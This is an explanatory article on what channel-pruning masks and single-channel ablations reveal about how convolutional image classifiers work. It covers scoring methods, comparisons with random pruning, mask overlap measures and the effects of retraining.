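# What channel pruning masks and feature maps show about how an image classifier works

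## Channels, feature maps and what it means to rely on them

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly for images. An image classifier of this kind takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". The network has a number of layers between the picture and the scores, and a typical layer has dozens or hundreds of parallel *channels*. Each channel produces a grid of numbers, its *feature map*, with high values where some pattern occurs in the picture and low values elsewhere. Training determines these patterns by adjusting the network's weights until the scores are right on a large set of labelled examples.

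Trained networks of this kind usually have more channels than they need. Engineers *prune* them by removing some of the channels and often training the rest a little further, which gives a smaller network that classifies nearly as well. The *pruning mask* records which channels were kept and which were removed. Whether it also shows which channels the network relies on depends on what happens inside a layer when a channel is removed, and on what "relies on" means.

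### From input maps to output maps

A *kernel* is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. It slides across a feature map, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, explain, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid. A kernel with positive weights in its left column and negative weights in its right column, for example, gives large sums wherever a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right. (A signal engineer would call this cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the kernel first. The difference does not matter when training sets the weights.)

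A layer normally receives many maps at once. Each input map then gets its own kernel, and the layer adds the resulting grids together, position by position, along with one constant. In the notation of Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, slightly simplified:

$$A^{l}_{j} = \sum_{i=1}^{C_{\text{in}}} w^{l}_{j,i} * A^{l-1}_{i} + b^{l}_{j}$$

Here $A^{l-1}_{i}$ is the $i$-th input map, $w^{l}_{j,i}$ is the kernel that connects input channel $i$ to output channel $j$, the star stands for the sliding operation, and $b^{l}_{j}$ is the constant, or bias. Most networks then apply a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and pass the result to the next layer.

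All the weights that produce one output channel make up a *filter*, which is a stack of kernels, one for each input channel. The filter stays the same from picture to picture, while the feature map changes. Usage of these terms varies. Hamblin and colleagues warn that some papers use "filter" and "kernel" as synonyms, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses "convolution kernel" for the whole block of a layer's weights.

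One layer of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels. It has 128 filters of 64 kernels each, which makes 8,192 kernels. Each kernel contains nine weights, so the layer has 73,728 weights, plus 128 biases. For *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016), Li, Kadav and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In that version, the layer outputs 16 by 16 maps, and each entry in them starts as a sum of 576 products.

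The next layer weights each channel's map and adds it to all the others before doing anything else, so it never uses one channel's map on its own. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes channels as "optimized to be jointly useful". Nothing in training requires any one of them to stand for a recognisable thing.

### Masks over channels, kernels and weights

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, write a channel mask as a row of switches. Each switch $g_j$ is either 0 or 1 and multiplies one whole feature map:

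$$\tilde{A}^{l}_{j} = g_j \cdot \text{ReLU}\left(A^{l}_{j}\right), \qquad g_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting $g_j = 1$ changes nothing, while setting $g_j = 0$ makes the map blank for every picture and removes a term from the next layer's sum. A mask for the example layer is a list of 128 ones and zeros.

Other work applies the mask to the weights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Compression (HiReLC)* (2026) multiplies each filter's weights by its mask entry. The two methods give the same result only if the bias is also set to zero. If the weights are zero but the bias remains, the formula above gives a map with the same constant everywhere, and a positive constant still shifts every sum in the next layer.

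Removing a channel also leaves some kernels in the next layer with nothing to act on, and Li and colleagues delete those as well. In their VGG-16 the next layer has 128 output channels, so one removed channel costs 64 kernels in its own layer and 128 in the next. Finer masks remove much less at a time:

| What one zero removes | Mask entries for the example layer | Weights lost per zero |
|---|---|---|
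| A channel | 128 | 576, plus 1,152 in the next layer |
| A kernel | 8,192 | 9 |
| A single weight | 73,728 | 1 |

The choice of what to prune depends on the purpose. Removing channels leaves a narrower but otherwise ordinary network, which runs faster on standard hardware. Removing scattered single weights leaves grids of the same size with some entries set to zero, and Li and colleagues point out that these save time only with special software. But a channel can contain important connections along with useless ones, so accuracy is harder to maintain when whole structures are removed, as *SPRUNN* (2026) notes. Hamblin and colleagues prune kernels because they want to understand the network rather than speed it up. Each kernel links two channels, so their mask also shows which channels remain connected. They leave the surviving weights unchanged, so whatever they find was already in the original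 network.

The architecture sometimes determines part of the mask. In a residual network, a shortcut carries earlier maps forward and adds them, channel by channel, to the output of a later layer. Li and colleagues therefore had to remove matching channels together, and they chose which ones based on the filters on the shortcut. A channel may then have a 1 in the later layer's mask only because its partner on the shortcut was kept, regardless of how useful the channel itself is.

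VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional feature maps, so there are $2^{4224}$ possible channel masks, a number with 1,272 digits. Molchanov and colleagues observe that nobody can try them all. Any published mask therefore comes from a shortcut procedure, usually one that scores the channels, removes the low scorers and retrains, and other masks may work just as well.

### Two reasons for removing parts

Pruning goes back to two papers of 1989 with rather different aims. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted better learning, but they also wanted to understand what they had trained. Open up a network, they complained, and "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Their remedy was to ask of each unit (the counterpart of a channel in networks without convolutions) how much worse the network does without it:

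$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

where $E$ is the error on the training examples. They attached to each unit a coefficient that passes its activity on at 1 and blocks it at 0, which is a channel mask in all but name.

The size of a weight can be a poor guide to how much a network relies on an input. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four inputs, one of which predicted the answer perfectly while two others correlated with the answer less well. The weights followed the correlations, at 3.15 for the perfect input and 1.23 and 0.83 for the two weaker ones. But the relevance score was 5.36 for the perfect input and close to zero for the others.

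Another of Mozer and Smolensky's experiments makes masks harder to interpret. A network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features. Either of two different pairs of features is enough to do this, but the full network used nearly all seven, since six of them correlate with the direction. Mozer and Smolensky then removed the inputs one at a time, retraining between removals, until two were left. In all 100 runs they got a correct pair, sometimes one and sometimes the other. This is a complete success if the goal is a small network, but neither pair describes what the full network was doing.

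In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla mainly wanted to make a network smaller. They took a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters, and removed single weights by setting them to zero and freezing them there. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in performance. They also predicted how much damage the deletions would do before retraining, by adding up the estimated effect of each deletion on its own. The prediction held for about 800 deletions, after which the actual damage was greater than predicted. So removing many parts together can do harm even when removing any one of them would not.

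### Necessary, sufficient and used

"The network relies on this channel" can mean at least three things.

Relying on a channel can mean that the channel is *necessary*, so performance falls without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines necessity this way and names ablation as the test, which means switching the part off and measuring the effect. A part can be necessary by one measure of performance but not by another. When Le Cun and colleagues cut the entire second-to-last layer out of a larger digit reader, its squared error on new digits rose by 50%, but the share of digits it got wrong fell.

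Relying on a channel can mean that the channel belongs to a *sufficient* set, one that preserves the behaviour when everything else is switched off. This definition is too easy to satisfy, since the full network is a sufficient set and includes every channel. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of language models, makes the same point and adds the requirement that a good set be minimal. A set can also suffice for some images but fail on slightly changed versions of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for small sufficient sets of filters in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Sets of about 16 filters that passed on sampled inputs stayed faithful under all small changes to those inputs only 46.5% of the time. Sets of about 19 filters, chosen with a method that proves agreement, always stayed faithful.

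Or it can mean that the channel is *used*, meaning that it carries signal to the output in the network as it stands, with nothing removed. This is probably what most people have in mind, and it is the hardest to establish, because every ablation changes the network. Looking at the feature map is not enough. A map that activates for dogs shows a correlation with dogs, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a correlation does not license a claim about effects on the output. Tracing influence one layer at a time is not enough either. Mueller (2024) borrows a philosopher's example in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the hiker would also have survived with no boulder. Likewise, a channel can alter the next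 layer's maps, and those maps can affect the output, without the output depending on the channel.

These claims come apart, and simple cases show how.

*Necessary, but outside a sufficient set.* Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with six parts and two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. The first part copies $b$, the second and third copy $a$, the fourth and fifth are 1 only when $a$ and $b$ differ, and the sixth is always 0. The network outputs the XOR of the six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. This output always equals $b$.

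Deleting any one of the first five parts makes the answer wrong for some input. Yet the first part alone is enough to get the right answer for every input, and so are the second and fourth on their own. This happens because the parts cancel in pairs, so removing one leaves its partner uncancelled. Channels whose contributions cancel in the next layer's sum would behave the same way.

A component can be used without being necessary. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the bottle would still have broken with only one of the rocks. In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons can each drive a third close to its maximum activation, so removing one of them barely changes the third. Mueller cautions that contributions in a real network usually add up, in which case each removal has some effect.

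A channel can also seem necessary when it carries almost no information about the picture. Mozer and Smolensky noted that a bias could replace a unit whose activity is nearly constant. Setting such a channel to zero shifts all the next layer's sums, which may hurt accuracy. Setting it to its average value instead changes almost nothing, so any larger loss comes from using zero as the replacement.

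A channel can be sufficient for a behaviour without being used, like a rock that would have broken a bottle if another rock had not hit it first. Some networks contain backup components that have no effect until the main component fails. Mueller cites examples from language models. A mask that removed the main channel and kept the backup would preserve the behaviour using a channel that had contributed nothing to it before.

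The kind of test determines which of these cases a researcher will miss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares a component that needs both of its inputs with one that needs either. Disabling inputs one at a time reveals both inputs in the first case and neither in the second. Starting from a disabled network and restoring inputs one at a time reveals neither in the first case and both in the second. The order of testing also matters when a procedure removes parts in sequence. If either of two channels would do, removing the first changes nothing, so it stays out, and the second then becomes indispensable. The mask records a 0 for the first channel and a 1 for the second only because of the order in which they were tested, though both did the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which a step-by-step search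 by restoration recovers only one of two inputs that are both required.

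## Ranking channels, removing them and retraining

Most published channel masks come from compression work. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, set out the usual recipe, which typically starts at the last convolutional layer and works backwards:

1. Compute a score for every filter in the layer.
2. Keep a fixed number of filters with the highest scores and delete the others.
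3. Fine-tune the network briefly.
4. Go to the previous layer and repeat.
5. After the first layer, fine-tune the whole network for longer.

The score does not determine how many filters to remove from each layer in step 2. Li and colleagues chose these numbers by pruning each layer on its own and measuring accuracy. They removed few or no filters from layers where accuracy fell quickly. They then pruned all the layers together and retrained the network once, for a quarter of the original training time. This removed 64% of the parameters in their VGG-16, and its error on CIFAR-10 went from 6.75% to 6.60%.

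The mask can also depend on which weights are counted when ranking filters. Removing filters from one layer leaves some kernels in the next layer without input. Li and colleagues compared scoring the next layer's filters with and without the weights in those unused kernels. A filter whose largest weights are in unused kernels ranks high if those weights are counted and low if they are not. Leaving them out gave better accuracy, especially when many filters were removed.

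### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the L1 norm of the filter, which is the sum of its weights with the signs ignored:

$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{C_{\text{in}}} \sum_{u} \left| w_{j,i,u} \right|$$

Here $u$ runs over the entries of each kernel, and the calculation needs no images. Li and colleagues reason that a filter with small weights tends to produce a weak feature map, which adds little to the next layer's sums.

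Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, score the feature map instead. They run $N$ images through the network and count how many of the map's $M$ positions are zero after ReLU:

$$\text{APoZ}_j = \frac{1}{N M} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{p=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[ A_{j,p}(k) = 0 \right]$$

APoZ stands for "average percentage of zeros". The method removes channels with a high percentage first, on the grounds that a map full of zeros contributes almost nothing to later layers. In VGG-16, measured on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the layer averages ranged from 31% in an early layer to 93% in the last convolutional layer. But a channel that responded to only one ImageNet class would be blank for 99.9% of a balanced set of images, so averaging over all classes would put it among the first to be removed.

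Entropy is a way to catch channels that respond in the same way to everything. For each image, take the average of the channel's feature map, and sort these averages into $b$ bins. If $p_{jq}$ is the share of images that land in bin $q$, the score is

$$E_j = -\sum_{q=1}^{b} p_{jq} \log p_{jq}$$

A channel whose average always lands in the same bin scores 0, and one whose averages spread evenly over four bins scores $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Mittal and colleagues point out that a channel can have high entropy even if all its activations are weak, so they also tried multiplying the entropy by the mean activation.

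Activation times gradient is an estimate of what would happen to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, if the channel went blank. Near its current value, the loss $C$ changes roughly in a straight line with each activation. Changing an activation from $A$ to 0 therefore changes the loss by about $-A \cdot \partial C / \partial A$. Molchanov and colleagues, whose mask notation appeared earlier, average this product over the map and take its size:

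$$\Theta_j = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{p=1}^{M} \frac{\partial C}{\partial A_{j,p}} A_{j,p} \right|$$

They then average the estimate over images. This takes little compute, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all channels. Switching off each channel in turn and measuring the lost accuracy is more direct but much slower. The method's weakness is its straight-line assumption, which may not hold when setting a channel to zero is a large step.

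The last common score comes from batch normalisation, a step that many networks apply between the convolution and the ReLU. It subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and a learned shift $\beta_j$:

$$\hat{A}_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{A_j - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. After the division all channels vary equally, so the size of $\gamma_j$ determines how much channel $j$ varies afterwards. Liu, Li and colleagues used $|\gamma_j|$ as a score in their 2017 paper *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, and added a penalty during training that pushes many of the scales towards zero.

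### Rescaling a filter

A small calculation shows how loosely some of these scores are tied to what the network does. Take a layer with ReLU and no normalisation. Multiply one filter and its bias by 10, and divide by 10 the kernels in the next layer that act on its map. If $z$ is the channel's value before ReLU and $v$ is a weight in the next layer, then

$$\frac{v}{10} \cdot \text{ReLU}(10z) = \frac{v}{10} \cdot 10\,\text{ReLU}(z) = v \cdot \text{ReLU}(z)$$

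The next layer gets the same sums as before, and the classifier gives the same scores for every picture, but the filter's L1 norm is now ten times as large. Suppose a layer has three filters with norms of 3, 8 and 12, and one must be removed. The rule removes the first filter. If the first filter is rescaled, its norm becomes 30 and the rule removes the second instead, so two networks that compute the same function get different masks.

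| Score | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|
| L1 norm of the filter | Ten times as large |
| Share of zeros | None |
| Entropy | None if each channel's own range sets its bins; otherwise it can change |
| Activation times gradient | None, since the activation grows tenfold and the gradient shrinks tenfold |
| Batch-normalisation scale | Ten times as large, if $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the numbers multiplied |

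Batch normalisation makes things worse for the L1 norm. Multiplying the filter by 10 then has practically no effect on the output even if the next layer stays the same, because the normalisation divides the factor out again. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, mention this objection to norm-based scores. (The Li of this paper is not the Li of the 2016 paper.)

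In practice, most training runs penalise large weights, and a penalty on squared weights is smallest when a channel's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large overall. In a layer without normalisation, a filter with small weights therefore tends to have small weights after it too, so its norm may carry some information about the channel's effect. That information comes from the training method and is not guaranteed by the function itself. A score can also pass the rescaling test and still be poor, as with the share of zeros, which can miss the specialist.

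### Random choice as a control

If a score finds the channels that a network relies on, it should clearly beat a random choice that removes equally many channels from each layer. Mittal and colleagues ran this comparison on VGG-16 and ImageNet. They removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the filters in every layer, fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the training images) after each layer, and finished with 12 epochs on a tenth of the training data. The unpruned network had an accuracy of about 0.69. These are the accuracies after pruning and fine-tuning:

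| How the filters were chosen | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.650 | 0.569 | 0.415 |
| L1 norm | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.436 |
| Mean activation | 0.652 | 0.570 | 0.409 |
| Share of zeros | 0.647 | 0.564 | 0.422 |
| Entropy | 0.641 | 0.549 | 0.405 |
| Entropy times mean activation | 0.637 | 0.550 | 0.401 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.636 | 0.543 | 0.379 |

Only the L1 norm beats random choice by more than a tiny margin at all three levels, and three of the scores do worse than random choice at every level. When the final fine-tuning uses the full training set, the L1 norm's advantage at 50% shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6. The table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated random draws, so differences of half a point mean little. On ResNet-50, a deeper network with shortcuts, random choice did slightly better than the L1 norm at every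 level, for example 0.683 against 0.677 with half the filters removed from 16 layers.

Mittal and colleagues took this as evidence of plasticity, meaning that the surviving filters adapt during fine-tuning more or less regardless of which ones they are. They also checked whether ranking the filters had advantages that final accuracy might hide. Networks pruned at random recovered as fast as the others and worked equally well as the basis of an object detector. Their accuracy just after each cut was also no worse, except in the first four layers, where pruning by L1 norm did less damage. But this last result is weak evidence about the original network, because they had already fine-tuned after every earlier cut.

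One of their experiments resembles the way people interpret masks. They picked 52 ImageNet classes and scored each filter by the gradient of the loss on images from those classes alone, so a mask made from the scores would look like a map of what the network uses for those classes. Choosing filters by this score worked less well than choosing them at random. After fine-tuning on the same classes, the accuracies at the three levels of pruning were 0.857, 0.795 and 0.655 with the score, and 0.859, 0.820 and 0.692 with random choice.

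Li and colleagues (2016), however, found that removing the smallest filters works better than removing the same number at random. Paganini and Forde (2020) show in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* that the amount of pruning and what gets pruned also matter. They trained LeNet, a small network, on MNIST's handwritten digits. In each round they removed 20% of what was left in every layer, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained again.

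After ten rounds of pruning, about 11% of the network remained. Removing whole channels and units by L1 norm left accuracy at 82.2%, compared with 79.2% when they were chosen at random. Removing the smallest single weights left accuracy at 96.5%, while removing single weights at random left it at 11.3%, no better than guessing. At this stage, the selection method mattered much more for single weights than for channels, where it made little difference. Two rounds later it mattered for channels too, with accuracy at 72.5% for the L1 norm and 45.5% for random choice.

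Paganini and Forde offer two explanations for the near-tie among channels. The channels may do such similar things that they are interchangeable, or some may matter more than others for reasons unrelated to their norms. A tie between a score and random choice rules out the score as a guide, but it does not show that all channels are equally important.

### Layer widths, fresh weights and shuffled masks

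If it matters little which channels survive, the number that survives in each layer may matter more. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues studied this using what they called random pruning, though they used the term differently from Mittal and colleagues. They chose the number of channels in each layer at random, then used a score to choose which ones to keep.

The procedure samples 100 sets of layer widths that fit a computing budget. For each set, it prunes the trained network and adjusts the surviving weights layer by layer to keep the feature maps close to the originals. It then fine-tunes the five most accurate networks for five epochs and the best of those for another 25 on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 cut to about 70% of its computation, six ways of scoring channels gave errors between 24.33% and 24.77%, compared with 23.85% for the full network. In a separate test, fine-tuning ResNet-50 for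 100 epochs instead of 25 lowered its error by 0.75 points, more than the 0.44-point gap between the best and worst scoring methods.

Li, Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that no score is clearly best. But they compare the scores only with each other, not with removing channels at random within a layer. The layer widths also differ between scores, so the pruned networks differ in more than the choice of channels. The experiment supports the view that widths and training time matter a lot, but it cannot show that removing any other channels would work as well.

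In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019), Liu, Sun and colleagues kept the pruned architecture but discarded the surviving weights and trained from a new random start. For the channel-pruning methods they examined, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning the inherited weights. They concluded that such methods are useful mostly for the architectures they find.

In earlier experiments by Li and colleagues (2016), inherited weights gave lower error. Their pruned ResNet-56 misclassified 8.69% of the CIFAR-10 test images when trained from scratch, against 6.94% with inherited weights. For VGG-16 the figures were much closer, at 6.88% and 6.60%. The training schedule may explain part of the disagreement with later results, since a network with new weights needs more training than one that only has to recover from pruning. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues ran a separate search for the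 layer widths of a ResNet-18, then retrained it from scratch for 90 epochs. Its error was 31.68%, about the same as that of their best network with inherited weights.

When training a pruned network from scratch succeeds, it removes any support for claims about particular channels, because without the original weights the mask specifies only the width of each layer. For example, keeping the first 64 channels of a 128-channel layer gives the same design as keeping the last 64, since the channels have no special order once their weights are discarded.

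A mask over single weights differs from a channel mask because its zeros leave a pattern of connections that remains even if the weights' values are discarded. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020), Su, Chen and colleagues tested whether this pattern matters by shuffling the ones and zeros within each layer, which keeps the number of remaining weights per layer but changes their positions. They studied methods that look for a good subnetwork among a network's initial weights and then train it from there. Shuffling did not reduce the final accuracy.

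*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result for several methods that choose weights before training. Shuffling did lower accuracy when the masks came from removing the smallest weights after training. The positions in a mask can therefore carry information when the mask comes from a trained network and the remaining weights keep their trained values. Both shuffling studies prune single weights, while the studies by Mittal and colleagues and by both Li groups prune channels or whole filters. Channels and weights behaved differently in LeNet, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

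### How much masks overlap

A mask would be more convincing as a description of the network if different methods arrived at the same one. The usual measure of agreement is the *Jaccard distance*. Count the positions that both masks keep, divide by the positions that at least one of them keeps, and subtract the result from 1:

$$d_J(M_1, M_2) = 1 - \frac{|M_1 \cap M_2|}{|M_1 \cup M_2|}$$

Suppose a layer has eight channels. One mask keeps channels 1 to 4 and another keeps channels 3 to 6. They share two of the six channels that at least one of them keeps, so their similarity is 1/3 and their distance is 2/3.

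A third may sound like modest agreement, but it is roughly what chance gives. If two random masks each remove a share $s$ of the positions, then both keep a given position with probability $(1-s)^2$, and at least one keeps it with probability $1-s^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives the similarity to expect by chance:

$$\frac{(1-s)^2}{1-s^2} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a study of pruning in networks that gradually receive more labelled images, uses this formula as its baseline. The formula gives 1/3 for $s = 0.5$ and 0.026 for $s = 0.95$.

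Counting the positions where two masks agree is more misleading. Two random masks that each remove 95% of the weights agree on about 90.5% of positions, nearly always because both have a zero there.

Paganini and Forde used the Jaccard distance to compare masks that different pruning methods had produced from the same LeNet. Several of these subnetworks were about equally accurate but had "little to no overlap", so there was more than one adequate solution, as with Mozer and Smolensky's toy trains. The masks from the L1 norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) were the most alike, as expected, since both norms measure the same weights. The subnetworks also got different digits wrong.

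Two details weaken this result. The distance between masks grew with every round of pruning, but the distance between random masks would also grow, from 0.33 after one round to 0.94 after ten. Some layers of LeNet are also so small that overlap is a coarse measure. The second convolutional layer has six input channels, so two masks that each keep only one of them either match completely or not at all. In a follow-up paper, *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, Paganini and Forde (2020) found the same lack of overlap in a larger network, AlexNet. They also compared weight masks from different image collections. LeNets that had lost about 99% of their weights shared 6% to 10% of the surviving ones. Chance would give about 1% if the survivors were spread evenly over the network, but the method prunes some layers far more than others, which raises the overlap expected by chance. A fair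 baseline would use random masks with the same number of survivors in each layer.

The comparisons between methods all start from identical initial weights because the order of channels within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping channels 5 and 9, together with the matching kernels in the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged. Nothing in training puts similar filters at the same position in two networks with different random starts, so a low overlap between their masks doesn't show that the networks work differently. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of networks that detect intrusions in internet-connected devices, masks from different random starts shared only about 12% of their surviving weights. We can't tell from this figure whether the networks kept different functions or the same functions in different places.

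*One Loop, Two Gains* avoids this problem by varying only the data. All its networks had the same initial weights and the same first batch of labelled images, and their weight masks were identical at first. Then six different rules selected which images to label next. After one such step the masks diverged sharply, although at 95% sparsity they still overlapped far more than expected by chance. So a mask depends partly on the particular training images, and it seems to depend partly on the initial weights and data the runs shared.

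High overlap between masks needs just as much care. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) finds almost no difference between masks based on weight size and masks from CHITA, a far more elaborate method, whereas random masks differ widely. *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2021) compares weight size with a prediction of each weight's size at the end of training. In the first ten epochs of training a ResNet-20, the two scores kept over 95% of the same weights. Neither result independently confirms that large weights are the important ones. In the 2021 paper, the predicted sizes nearly match the current ones, so the two scores would rank the weights in almost the same order whether or not large weights were important.

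A mask can also be stable within one training run. *One-Cycle Structured Pruning via Stability-Driven Subnetwork Search* (2025) checks after each epoch which filters would survive pruning, and prunes permanently once that list stops changing. A penalty that shrinks whole filters makes the list settle sooner. This is a sensible way to decide when to prune, but the next run may produce a different list.

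The best evidence that masks recur across runs comes from *Signing the Supermask* (Koster, Grothe and Rettinger, 2022). They freeze a random network and use gradient descent to find a mask that keeps each weight, removes it or flips its sign. On MNIST, a network without convolutions reached 97.48% accuracy with 3.77% of its weights. They repeated each of their smaller experiments 50 times with new random weights and masks, and found "strikingly similar subnetworks".

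They caution that masks agreed most in the largest and sparsest layers, and that very sparse layers look alike by chance. Their two-layer convolutional network kept 0.6% of its weights, and two random masks that sparse would agree on 98.8% of positions.

However, chance does not fully explain which weights were removed. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the masks removed 97.2% of the weights on average, and they removed the same 54% in all 50 runs. If each run had removed weights independently at random, only $0.972^{50}$, or about 24%, would have been removed every time. In addition, 284 of the 784 input pixels lost all their connections in every run. Koster and colleagues found that the fully disconnected pixels match the image background.

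Here the masks reflect a real property of the pictures. The comparison also works because pixel 1 is the same pixel in every run. Channels inside a network have no such fixed identity, so the result does not mean that channel masks would recur in the same way. It also does not contradict Paganini and Forde, who compared different methods, trained the surviving weights and used a measure that ignores shared zeros.

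### What a mask shows after retraining

Retraining can restore accuracy lost to pruning. Hu and colleagues removed the units whose outputs were most often zero from several late layers of VGG-16 at once, including two fully connected layers. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 68.36% to 25.96%, then rose to 69.55% after retraining.

The mask was the same before and after retraining. If it had included every unit the original network relied on, accuracy should not have collapsed when the others were removed. The removed units were silent most of the time, but together they contributed a good deal to accuracy. Retraining then changed the remaining units until the network could work without the removed ones. The slight gain over the original is not evidence that the removed units did harm, because it could have come from the extra training. Hu and colleagues list the same accuracy for the unpruned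 network before and after fine-tuning, so that network apparently got no extra training.

Hu and colleagues also found that mostly silent units reappeared when they trained a smaller network from scratch. In one layer of the original LeNet, 33 of 500 units output zero more than 90% of the time. In the smaller version, which had 420 units in that layer, 40 did. Training seems to produce such units even in a narrower layer, so their presence is a poor guide to how many units the task needs.

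We can learn more about the original network from a mask when the remaining filters are less free to change during retraining. In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) pruned trained networks once, froze the pruned layers and retrained only the output layer. They chose filters with a new score, based on how a filter's weights line up with differences in the output layer between right and wrong answers. With 70% of the parameters removed, a six-layer network lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a two-layer one lost 7.74 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, VGG-16 lost 20.46 points.

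Under the same restriction, pruning by their score recovered more accuracy than random pruning. Because the surviving filters kept the weights they had learned in the full network, this supports a claim about the filters themselves. Illeperuma and colleagues describe the retained units as a functional circuit for the task, but a new output layer can combine the surviving channels in ways the old one never did. The result therefore shows that these channels contain enough information for the task, at least on the easier images, but not how the original network used that information.

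Full retraining weakens the claim further. A mask then shows that a network with these widths, starting from these weights, can learn the task. The kept channels are sufficient only after their weights have changed. The mask does not show that they were sufficient before, and it gives no evidence that the removed channels were unnecessary or unused. The number of channels kept in each layer is usually the more trustworthy part of the mask, unless the engineer fixed it in advance.

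Saying more about particular channels also requires measuring at least the accuracy before any retraining and the accuracy of random masks that remove the same number of channels from each layer.

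## Removing one channel at a time from a frozen network

Retraining makes a pruning mask hard to interpret because it changes the channels that survive. To avoid this, a researcher can switch off one channel in a trained network without retraining it and measure how much worse the network classifies a set of test images. The researcher then switches that channel back on and repeats the test with the next one. Because the other channels don't change, each measurement describes the original network. For VGG-16, this takes 4,224 runs through the test images, one for each feature map.

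The harm done by removing a single channel from a frozen network measures how much the network needs that channel. The result depends on how researchers define harm and on what the next layer receives in place of the missing feature map. Both choices have changed what researchers concluded.

### Selective channels and overall accuracy

A channel that responds to one class and ignores the rest is easy to describe, and it is tempting to assume that it also matters a lot. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this assumption. They averaged each channel's feature map over all positions, then over the images of each class, and defined *class selectivity* as

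$$\text{selectivity}_j = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's highest average response to any class, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all the other classes. ReLU outputs are never negative, so selectivity ranges from 0 (the same response to every class) to 1 (a response to one class only). A channel that averages 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes has a selectivity of $(6-2)/(6+2) = 0.5$.

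Morcos and colleagues then set channels to zero one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each channel's selectivity. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network without convolutions, trained on MNIST. It was −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective channels may even be harmful, and that explaining a network through such channels may be misleading.

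Pooling channels from different layers can reverse the correlation between selectivity and the harm done by removal. In these networks, selectivity rises from early to late layers, while removing a channel does more harm in early layers. Suppose an early layer has two channels with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. A late layer has two channels with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective channel does more harm, but the rank correlation across all four channels is −0.6.

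Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, in networks without convolutions. Across layers, their measure of selectivity was a poor guide to importance, but within single layers of ReLU networks, more selective neurons were more important. Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the earlier result from Morcos and colleagues, who also looked at layers separately and found a negative relationship between selectivity and importance in early layers and none in later ones. The two studies used different architectures and procedures. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, arguing that removing one neuron from a network with many spares often changes too little to measure.

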